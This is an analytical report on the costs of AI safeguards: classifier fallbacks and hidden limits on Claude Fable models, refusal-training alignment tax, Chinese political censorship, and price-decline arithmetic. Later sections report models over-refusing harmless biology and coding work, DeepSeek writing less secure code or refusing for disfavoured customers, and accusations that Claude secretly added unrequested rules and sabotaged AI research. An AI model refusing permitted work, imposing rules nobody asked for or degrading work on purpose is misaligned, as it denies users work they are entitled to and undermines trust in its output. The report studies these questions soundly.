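Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Even if the model failed every affected request, an average score would fall by only 0.03 points. The effect on those organizations could be large, however. If 0.1% of organizations sent all the affected requests and each had average traffic, the limits would apply to 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if the organizations are AI developers, which probably send far more traffic than average.

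Hiding a safeguard's interventions makes it harder to attack, because attackers can't see which attempts failed. But it also prevents honest users from noticing and reporting mistakes. Someone who receives a poor answer can't tell whether the problem was too hard, the model made an error, or a classifier intervened, and they don't know to try a different model. The scoring rules for refusals wouldn't help, because a tester would have no refusals to count.

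In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) describes the backlash that began within hours of the model's release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Anthropic apologised and said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Within two days of the launch, it had replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. The visible safeguard may therefore have affected more harmless requests than the hidden one, while making each mistake much easier to deal with.

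### False positives after the launch

Anthropic acknowledged from the start that Fable's classifiers were stricter than it would like and would sometimes flag harmless requests. It had prioritized broad coverage over precision to release the model sooner. It planned to narrow the classifiers later, though at first it made one of them stricter.

Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier when it restored access to Fable after a suspension. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's results before and after the suspension. Mercor makes tests of professional work, including APEX-SWE for software engineering and APEX-Agents for law, banking and consulting.

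| Test | June release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, all tasks | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the loss was in observability, which means finding the cause of a fault from the records of a running system. This work might be hard for a classifier to distinguish from investigating a system in order to attack it. Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier, which it says flags more harmless coding and debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8.

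Opus scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, about 20 points below the original Fable. By the blend formula, Fable's 10.7-point loss means the classifier diverted roughly half of the tasks, if the flagged tasks were typical. Fable with the classifier still scored 9.5 points higher than Opus. Lawyers, bankers and consultants doing the kind of work represented in APEX-Agents would have noticed no difference.

By September, results were mixed. Vals AI found that Fable 5.1 still frequently refused biology and cybersecurity tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Vals AI recorded fallback in 23 of 267 attempts, or 8.6%, compared with the 20.9% that Anthropic had reported for the original Fable. That suggests an improvement, although Vals AI and Anthropic used different settings. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens across its index, which can't be compared directly with the earlier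 figure of 8% because that was a share of tasks. LatchBio found that the safeguards still refused many harmless biology requests along with dangerous ones.

### Which diverted requests count as a loss

Every diverted task counts the same in these test scores, but people have good reason to judge the tasks differently. If someone asks for a working attack on a hospital's computers, the safeguard is meant to withhold the answer. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Fable in a mode that blocks requests instead of passing them to Opus, and Fable made no progress on the tests. That is an enormous loss of capability compared with Mythos, but for Anthropic this result made a public release possible.

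From this point of view, to argue from equal cost is to count as a disadvantage the model's refusal to do things nobody should want it to do. An unconstrained model is more capable in the sense that it will also do those things. If Anthropic had considered Fable too dangerous to release without safeguards, the realistic alternative for most users was Opus 4.8, not an unconstrained Fable. Fable matched or outperformed Opus 4.8 on all four paired tests.

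An honest user whose request is flagged loses something even when the policy is justified. Such users probably make up nearly all of those affected, because attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 sessions are attacks, and a classifier catches all 10 but flags 4% of sessions in total. It flags 4,000 sessions, and 3,990 of them belong to people who meant no harm. These numbers are invented, but the result is similar whenever a classifier flags far more sessions than there are attacks.

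Better classifiers can remove only some of these false positives. If a classifier mistakes a debugging question for a hacking attempt, more training data might correct the error. But when a cancer researcher asks Fable about cell biology and gets an answer from Opus, the classifier has worked as Anthropic intended, since the policy covers most of biology. Even with a perfect classifier, the researcher would lose the better answer unless Anthropic changed the policy, and changing it is difficult when the same knowledge can help develop a therapy or a weapon.

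A broad policy is much easier to defend when flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused. On GPQA Diamond, refusing 40% of the questions lowered the score by nearly 38 points, and sending those questions to Opus instead recovered all of the lost points. Because honest users lose so little when a request is wrongly flagged, a developer can flag more doubtful requests and catch more attacks. That loss grows with the gap in capability between the two models, so if Fable's successors improve faster than their fallback models, affected users will lose more at the same false positive rate.

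A developer can also base access on who is asking. Anthropic gives some organizations that defend critical software access to Mythos without the cybersecurity safeguards, and it planned a similar program that would give biologists Fable without the biology and chemistry classifiers. Such programs remove the loss for the people they admit without helping anonymous attackers. But Anthropic planned to start the biology program with a small number of researchers, and a student or an independent programmer may never qualify.

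## Whether safety training and political censorship weaken a model on other tasks

Safety training can weaken a model even on questions that no classifier flags, because teaching it to refuse changes the same weights it uses for everything else. In one experiment, crude refusal training nearly halved a reasoning model's average score in mathematics and science, though studies of more careful methods report losses of around 1%. The evidence shows that politically censored models refuse many questions but lose little general reasoning ability. Anthropic deliberately trained Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, to be less useful for AI research.

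### How refusal training can damage other abilities

At each step of training, software calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's error on some examples would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. If the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, the model gets better at refusing, but it may get worse at algebra or French, because the calculation doesn't include errors on those tasks and they may depend on some of the same weights.

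Sun and colleagues treat this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets worse at an old one. For a small training step, the damage to an old ability is roughly the sum, over all weights, of how far each weight moves times that weight's effect on the ability. If a step moves one weight by 3 units and another by 4, and algebra depends only on the first, then only the 3-unit movement can harm algebra.

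Besides forgetting, Sun and colleagues mention poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals and the quirks of particular benchmarks as reasons a score might fall. For example, a model that learns to refuse harmless chemistry questions loses points on a chemistry test even though it still has the knowledge to answer them.

This loss doesn't add inference overhead by itself, because each token takes the same computation as before. It adds overhead only if the developer uses longer reasoning or more attempts to regain the score.

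### InstructGPT

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) found that training on human ratings lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common sense), and a French-to-English translation test.

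OpenAI reduced the performance losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on predicting ordinary text while the model learned to write answers that people rated highly. This counteracted changes that improved the ratings but weakened older skills. The resulting model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The method used more computation during training but added none at inference.

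Raters still preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and mixing in pretraining data did not make them like the answers less. Losing a few points on reading comprehension mattered little to customers who wanted a model that did what they asked. But we can learn little from these results about how much teaching a model to refuse weakens it on other tasks.

### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

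Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested refusals more directly in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They then gave it safety training with one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with one short sentence of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain's examples contain longer reasoning that leads to a safe answer.

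The table shows the model's accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), doctoral-level science (GPQA Diamond) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500). The last column shows how often a separate moderation model judged answers to harmful prompts to be harmful.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
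| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Of the two safety datasets, the one that made the model safer also reduced its ability more. Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average score by 31 points, to below the Qwen model's score before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered the average by 7 points and left nearly a third of the answers harmful.

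Recovering even the smaller loss, 7 points, could take about 2.7 times the compute if the model gained 5 points each time its compute doubled, as typical leading models do on CursorBench. That is an overhead of about 167%, far above the 24% for Anthropic's first published classifiers. The comparison is rough because the 5-point figure comes from much larger models on coding tasks.

There are good reasons not to assume that commercial models would lose as much. Qwen had acquired its extra reasoning ability from only about 1,000 worked examples, and an ability learned from so few may be unusually easy to disturb. Huang and colleagues also added the safety training separately, at the end, whereas a large developer can mix safety examples with mathematics and code. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems, which account for almost half of SafeChain's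 average loss.

The same kind of data also did much less harm in another experiment. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the dataset in *SafeChain*, used it to train two smaller reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models became safer and kept their performance across six reasoning benchmarks. The loss therefore depends on the model and the training recipe as well as the examples.

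### Methods that avoid most of the loss

Before each safety training step changes the weights, Sun and colleagues try to remove the part that would harm the model's other abilities. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, uses small sets of ordinary examples, such as reasoning and coding problems, to estimate which directions of change would affect those abilities. It then subtracts any movement in those directions from the safety step. In the example with two weights, the method would cancel the 3 units that affect algebra and keep the 4 that don't.

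Because the important directions shift as the model changes, the software has to re-estimate them periodically. This adds some computation to training but none to answering requests. The protection is approximate because it assumes small steps, and it covers only abilities that resemble the ordinary examples, so if a developer includes no French in those examples, the method may not protect the model's French.

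Sun and colleagues compared the method with a standard sequence of two safety-training stages. Their "average gain" rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 19.7% to 33.0% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This average seems to combine safety scores with scores for truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness. The increase supports the claim that the method improves the overall trade-off, but a model could raise its average by becoming much safer while losing some general ability.

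In other studies, the remaining loss was around 1%. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) reports that Niu and colleagues (2026) used a similar projection and lost less than 1% on most benchmarks, but up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding. Mou and colleagues (2025) kept the loss within 1% by restricting safety training to a small number of directions. Both found the largest losses in mathematics and coding, which is consistent with the large losses in Huang's experiment. A small average loss could therefore hide a larger one on the tasks people buy reasoning models for.

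A developer can also try to shape a model's behavior from the start of training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how the training text portrayed AI. When they added many documents about AI systems behaving well, the models chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios instead of 45%, with only a small loss on general benchmarks. The scenarios test how a model says it would act when it has a chance to misbehave, not whether it refuses to help someone make a weapon, so this method might not replace refusal training.

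All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies sell. A leading developer could settle much of the question by training two versions of a large model, with and without the safety examples, and publishing both models' scores.

### The angle between safety and ability

Young offers a geometric explanation of why some safety training is much more damaging than other training. A model's activations at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another makes the model better at some task, such as algebra. The damage then depends on the angle between the two directions.

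Developers usually limit how far safety training can move a model from where it started. Call that distance *B*, and the angle α. If training moves the model straight in the safety direction, then

change in safety = *B*
change in ability = *B* × cos α

Suppose the angle between the safety and algebra directions is 120°. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so the model gains *B* in safety and loses 0.5*B* in algebra. Training could instead move the model at a right angle to the algebra direction, choosing the direction that improves safety most. Algebra then stays the same, and the safety gain is *B* × sin 120°, or about 0.87*B*, which is about 13% smaller. Gradient projection applies the same idea to the model's weights.

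The two directions don't interfere at 90°, so the model can become safer without losing ability, but at 180° they are exact opposites, and any gain in safety reduces its algebra ability by the same amount.

Young defines the "tax rate" as the square of the cosine, which is 0.25 at 120°. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the tax rate at 60° is also 0.25, even though moving towards safety at that angle would improve algebra by 0.5*B. Young describes an angle of 0° as an unavoidable trade-off, but by the formula, safety and ability rise together at that angle. The tax rate measures how closely the two are connected, but predicting whether safety training will do harm also requires knowing the cosine's sign.

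Under the theory, part of the tax should also shrink as models get larger. In a space with *d* dimensions, two unrelated directions overlap by accident, and the average tax rate from each overlap is 1/*d*. With 100 unrelated abilities and 4,096 dimensions, the accidental part of the tax rate is about 100/4,096, or 2.4%. With 16,384 dimensions, it falls to 0.6%. But a larger model would not remove the overlap that exists because tasks have something in common. For example, explaining how a nerve agent works and explaining how a pesticide works draw on the same chemistry.

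Researchers could test Young's theory by measuring the loss on each task in models of several sizes. If the theory is right, the loss will shrink on some tasks and level off on others. Young points out that the results of Niu, Mou and others fit the theory but aren't evidence for it, since they would fit any theory in which the trade-off varies smoothly. The assumption that safety corresponds to one direction is also a strong simplification, because refusing to discuss a bomb and declining to flatter a user may have little in common inside the model.

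### Longer and shorter reasoning

Safety training can change the cost of a request by changing how long the model reasons. The DirectRefusal dataset, for example, contains only very short reasoning. A model trained on it might learn to reason briefly on every task, which would make it cheaper to run but worse at mathematics.

In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a model to begin its reasoning on harmful requests with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first", and left the rest of the reasoning alone. On a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, this reduced harmful answers by up to 90% while largely preserving performance on reasoning tests. If the model normally reasons for 1,000 tokens, the phrase adds 0.8%, and only on requests where it appears.

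SAFEPATH also needed about 296 times less compute than DirectRefusal, but that figure is for training, not inference.

Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's reasoning models gave safer answers when forced to skip their reasoning entirely. Doing this for every request would be impractical, because the models need to reason to solve hard problems.

When safety training changes the length of a model's reasoning, comparing scores alone can be misleading. For example, if training shortened the reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 800 and lowered the score by 2 points, and each doubling of compute added 5 points, the shorter reasoning would account for 5 × log₂(1,000/800), or 1.6 points, of the drop. Only 0.4 points would be a loss at equal compute, and the developer could regain the rest by using the compute it had saved. If training instead lengthened the reasoning by 25% and left the score unchanged,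 the model would need about 25% more compute for the same result, which a comparison of scores would miss.

### Political censorship

Chinese rules require public AI services to reflect "core socialist values", and Chinese developers train their models to avoid or reshape answers on many political subjects. This training targets different behaviour than ordinary safety training does, but it could weaken other abilities in the same way.

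Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. A historian who asks about the Tiananmen Square protests therefore gets less help from these models. But the questions were all political, so the results don't show whether the models are worse at other tasks.

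The model often seems to have the information it leaves out of its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers on 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive facts often appeared in the reasoning but were missing or reworded in the answer, so on those prompts the training had changed the model's answers more than its knowledge.

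#### R1 1776

A direct way to test whether censorship weakens a model on other tasks is to compare the censored model with a version that answers political questions. Perplexity, an American AI search company, released such a version of DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. The company reported in *Open-sourcing R1 1776* that the retrained model answered questions on censored topics and performed about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

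Perplexity's result is evidence that a model can stop censoring without getting better or worse at reasoning. It is weaker evidence that censorship never harmed the model's reasoning. If DeepSeek's political training had damaged the model's algebra, teaching it to discuss Taiwan would probably not repair the damage, and the two versions would still get the same score. To measure any loss from that training, researchers would need a copy of R1 from before it. Perplexity was also testing its own product on benchmarks it had chosen.

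#### Code for sensitive customers

For *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs while varying an irrelevant detail, such as who the software was for. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variations and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. It used the downloadable model, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the results.

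When the prompt contained no sensitive detail, 19% of the programs the model wrote had a serious security flaw. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. When the customer was connected to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused about 45% of the time. In some of these cases it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it, so the user still paid for the reasoning.

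The design isolates the effect of a phrase well because the task stays the same. The size of the effect is less certain. Each variation has only 250 prompts, and the Tibet result is one of the largest among 121, so chance may account for part of it. The effect on average performance would be tiny. If one coding request in 1,000 contained such a phrase, and the share of flawed programs rose by 8 percentage points on those requests, the overall share would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. The flaws could still be serious for a Tibetan organisation that relies on the model.

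CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not teach the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that the model may have learned negative associations with certain words during its political training, and that these affected unrelated work. If so, training on one subject weakened performance on another, but CrowdStrike had no access to the training and could not confirm this.

### The limit on AI research in Claude Fable 5.2

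Researchers usually study these losses as accidents, but Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that Anthropic deliberately used training to limit some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could speed up AI development. In the model's documentation, Anthropic maintains that ordinary programming is unaffected.

In Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Edwin Arbus, who handles communication with Anthropic's users, said that the company had trained Fable 5.2 to stay close to Claude Opus 5.5 in research on language models. This gives an idea of the size of the reduction, since a customer who pays for Fable to do this work should expect roughly what Opus would provide.

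The hidden limit that Anthropic withdrew in June affected only flagged requests, whereas a limit in the model's weights is always present. A limit in the weights needs no extra computation and can't wrongly flag a request, but the software also has no point at which it could notify users, so they have to read the documentation to learn about the limit.

Such a limit is also harder to measure, because comparing Fable with Mythos may not reveal it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. If the limit is in the shared weights, Mythos 5.2 has it too, and the comparison would show no loss.

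Anthropic may have a better baseline internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version before the launch, and thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one. That fits the reported limit, but the two versions may differ in other ways, and no published score shows the size of the gap.

Coding results offer only indirect evidence for Anthropic's claim about ordinary programming. Fable 5.2's best score on CursorBench 4.1 was about 3 points above Opus 5.5's, so the training did not reduce Fable's coding performance to Opus's level. An unrestricted Fable 5.2 might still have scored higher.

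Explanations for the limit are partly speculative. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates the company's own research, and thezvi considers it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model to keep it from doubling the pace of that research. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold anyway, based on the progress it expected from future models.

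#### The sabotage complaints

In late November, some users accused Claude of sabotage, a much more serious charge than limited ability. Playtech reports that the entrepreneur Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models sabotage AI research at every stage. He made a tool called DoNotSabotage that keeps AI research away from Claude. Jake Kozloski, who founded the dating service Keeper.AI, said that Claude had secretly added rules that ignored users' preferences about skin colour and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. He published parts of his sessions.

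Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the complaints to "excess caution". During a long task, Claude may write extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic has seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own projects, and is working on a fix. In the meantime, it recommends asking Claude to review its rules and delete the unnecessary ones.

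This could explain Kozloski's experience without any intention to harm his project, but neither the published extracts nor an apology from the chatbot is enough to tell whether it does. Drew Breunig, founder of the software company Cmpnd, pointed out that a model may accept blame and apologise even when its original decision was justified.

Excess caution may still cost users a lot of money. If Claude spends hours following a rule that nobody asked for, the user pays for that work and then for undoing it. When Anthropic has documented a limit, a customer can at least choose another model beforehand.

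CrowdStrike's method would be a good way to test the accusations. Someone could give Claude the same long programming task many times, describe it as AI research in half of the runs and as ordinary software in the other half, and have reviewers grade the code without knowing which description Claude was given. A consistent difference in grades would show that the description affects the quality of the work. Finding out whether Anthropic intended the difference would require evidence about the training.

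## Whether falling costs make the overhead small

Roodman estimates in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the price of a fixed AI capability has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, safety checks with a 1% overhead delay when a capability reaches a given price by a day or two, and checks with a 24% overhead delay it by about a month. The delay doesn't shrink as prices fall, because the same model without the checks gets cheaper just as quickly. It grows if answers get cheaper faster than the checks do.

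### Turning an overhead into a delay

Epoch AI's reply to the philosopher Toby Ord is the closest published match for the argument that falling costs make the overhead small. Ord had argued that reasoning models bring a lasting economic burden, because a developer pays for training once but for long reasoning on every request. Epoch AI answered that the burden shrinks as prices fall. If a job costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it, and the price falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The exchange was about reasoning models, but safety checks also recur with every request, so the reply applies to them too.

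Suppose an answer costs *C* today without checks, and the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year. After *y* years, the same answer with checks costs (1 + *t*) × *C* / *g*^*y*, where *t* is the overhead rate. The safeguarded developer matches today's unconstrained price when

(1 + *t*) × *C* / *g*^*y* = *C*, so *y* = ln(1 + *t*) / ln(*g*)

With an overhead of 23.7% and costs that fall fivefold each year, the delay is 0.213/1.609, or 0.13 years. The table gives the delay in days for the overhead rates that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, and for a check that uses as much computation as the answer.

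| Overhead rate | *g* = 1.67 | *g* = 5 | *g* = 13 | *g* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 5.3% | 37 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 19% | 124 | 39 | 25 | 16 |
| 23.7% | 151 | 48 | 30 | 20 |
| 100% | 493 | 157 | 99 | 65 |

The delay depends on the logarithm of *g*, so even very different estimates of a fast price decline give only moderately different delays. Raising *g* from 5 to 50 cuts the delay by a factor of 2.4. A slow decline has a larger effect, since the delay at a *g* of 1.67 is about three times as long as at 5.

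### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of *g* run from less than 2 to 900, mostly because researchers measure different things.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that could match a given score. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond at 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI puts the price decline for this score at 40-fold a year and found declines between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for other scores. It warned that the fastest declines were also the most recent and might not last.

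The price per token can overstate how much the cost of an answer has fallen, because newer models often write many more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model writes five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. It fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval includes zero decline. The study left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and covered many more models than Epoch AI's study.

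Newer models sometimes need fewer tokens to reach the same score. Epoch AI notes that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

The newest estimate, the 13-fold one, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats Roodman and Bye's most striking example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents, a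 roughly 725-fold decline in under 18 months. That is more than 80-fold a year, so the example is far from typical.

Capabilities get cheaper fastest when they are new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the report found that costs fall about 66% a quarter when a level of performance first appears and 32% a quarter two years later. These rates equal about 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year, so an overhead of 23.7% means a delay of 18 days for a new capability and 50 days for a two-year-old one. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a 31-fold annual decline for the highest range of GPQA scores and a 1.7-fold decline for the lowest. This pattern helps the counter-argument because the dispute is mostly about the best models.

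#### Prices and the developer's own costs

Part of the fast early decline in prices may come from shrinking profit margins, though. One explanation in the Epoch AI report is that developers can charge a high price for a new capability until competitors catch up. A smaller margin lowers the customer's bill without saving the developer any computation, so it doesn't free up computation for a safety check.

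To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year for these models. Part of that came from cheaper hardware, and the rest from a 3.2-fold annual improvement in how efficiently models use computation. For a developer's own spending, 4.6 is probably the better rate, and at that rate an overhead of 23.7% amounts to a delay of 51 days. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the delay would be 66 days.

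Developers also get some of the savings by spending more on training, either by training a small model for longer than usual or by training it on the answers of a larger one (distillation). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold saving at inference takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. The price of an answer therefore falls faster than the total cost of providing it, including training, especially for a model with few users.

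#### The slowest estimates

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu estimates how the posted price per token varies with capability across hundreds of models on sale, and then how the price at constant capability changes from month to month. That price fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%), which gives the 1.67 in the table. It did not fall at all from January to July 2026, more than a third of that period.

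An average over everything on sale includes many overpriced models, which a developer looking for the cheapest way to reach a score can ignore. That can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed capability level, and it fell only 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. Counting tokens per task might close some of the gap. Zhu's first version reported a decline in the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in the current version because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. The task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cheapest route, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

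The estimates in Du (2026), *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, are also at the low end, with token prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. At those rates, a 23.7% overhead would mean a delay of four to six months. These figures track prices within a class of models, so they may leave out much of the improvement in what each class can do.

A rate between 5 and 13 seems most reasonable for leading models, because the estimates in that range account for the number of tokens a task needs and track the models a cost-conscious buyer would choose. But other estimates are lower, so a delay of a few weeks is not certain.

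### Why the delay doesn't shrink

The main objection to the counter-argument is that prices fall for everyone. Suppose an answer costs $1.00 without checks and $1.25 with them, and prices fall tenfold a year.

| | Without checks | With checks | Difference | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1.00 | $1.25 | 25 cents | 35 days |
| After one year | 10 cents | 12.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 35 days |
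| After two years | 1 cent | 1.25 cents | 0.25 cents | 35 days |

As costs fall, the difference in cents almost disappears, but the safeguarded answer always costs 25% more and its developer stays 35 days behind. Every step of the counter-argument could be true, and the disadvantage would still remain as the equivalent of a fixed delay.

When costs fall faster, the delay is shorter in days, but more progress happens each day. An overhead of 23.7% is about 9% of the way to a tenfold reduction in cost, on a logarithmic scale, whether that reduction takes a year or a month. For two competing AI developers, quoting the delay in days therefore makes the disadvantage look smaller without changing it. Days are a better measure for people whose plans don't speed up along with AI. A hospital choosing software for next year would hardly notice a difference of two weeks.

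The delay would grow if prices fell more slowly. If *g* dropped from 13 to 2, an overhead of 23.7% would cause a delay of 112 days instead of 30. Epoch AI gives some reasons to expect a slowdown. Models below a certain size probably can't be capable general agents, however good their training. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured price declines may be faster than the declines for real work.

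### What "small" can mean

People who call the overhead small may mean that it is affordable, that the delay is short, or that it doesn't change which model is better, and one of these can be true when another is false.

For a fixed task, the overhead soon becomes affordable as inference costs fall. If answering a science question costs 30 cents, safety checks that add 23.7% to the cost add about 7 cents. If it costs 0.04 cents, they add about a hundredth of a cent.

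But people move on to harder tasks and better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got larger and reasoned for longer. If the overhead rate stays the same, the cost of the checks rises just as fast. A customer who always uses the best model and pays $10 for checks on a job this year would pay $30 to $180 next year.

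A developer's total bill can also grow. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If half of that quarter's spending went to inference, inference would cost about $20 billion a year at the same rate. Checks with an overhead rate of 1% would account for about $200 million of it, and checks with a rate of 23.7% for about $3.8 billion. A company with that budget can afford either, but the larger cost gives it a strong incentive to find a cheaper check.

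Growth also helps when chips are scarce and the checks reduce the number of requests a developer can serve. According to the same page, the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, a developer would make up for the capacity lost to a 23.7% overhead in 51 days. An unconstrained rival's capacity would have grown too, so the gap would again remain.

Even an affordable overhead with a short delay can change which model is the better buy. Suppose one model reaches a given score for $1.00 and its rival does so for $1.10. If safety checks add 5.3% to the first model's cost, it rises to $1.05 and the model remains cheaper. If they add 19%, it rises to $1.19, and a customer who compares only prices would switch. The result depends on how close the two models' prices were before the checks were added.

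### How long leads last

A developer with a head start can afford some delay. If it is *L* years ahead of an unconstrained rival, it stays ahead at equal cost as long as the overhead rate is below

*t* = *g*^*L* − 1

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows roughly how long such leads last. OpenAI's o1 took the top score in December 2024 and held it for 104 days, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 passed that model 16 days later. Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts them four months behind the best closed models as of May 2026.

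The table shows the highest overhead rate at which each lead would survive. The seven-week lead is an illustration between the two measured ones.

| Lead | *g* = 1.67 | *g* = 5 | *g* = 13 | *g* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2% | 7% | 12% | 19% |
| Seven weeks | 7% | 24% | 41% | 69% |
| 104 days (o1) | 16% | 58% | 108% | 205% |
| Four months (closed over open) | 19% | 71% | 135% | 268% |

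With a 1% overhead, a developer wouldn't lose any of these leads. With a 23.7% overhead, it would lose the 16-day lead at every rate of price decline in the table, and nearly all of a seven-week lead if prices fall fivefold a year.

This comparison is stricter than the index, which doesn't require models to cost the same. A developer that pays for checks out of its profits can still set the record on the day it releases the model. The record is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for o3's score of 147.1 runs from 145.3 to 148.5 and overlaps with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a delay of 30 days amounts to a little over one point. The loss at equal cost would probably be smaller, because some of that rise came from spending more on each task. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores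 improved only about half as fast when they held the cost constant.

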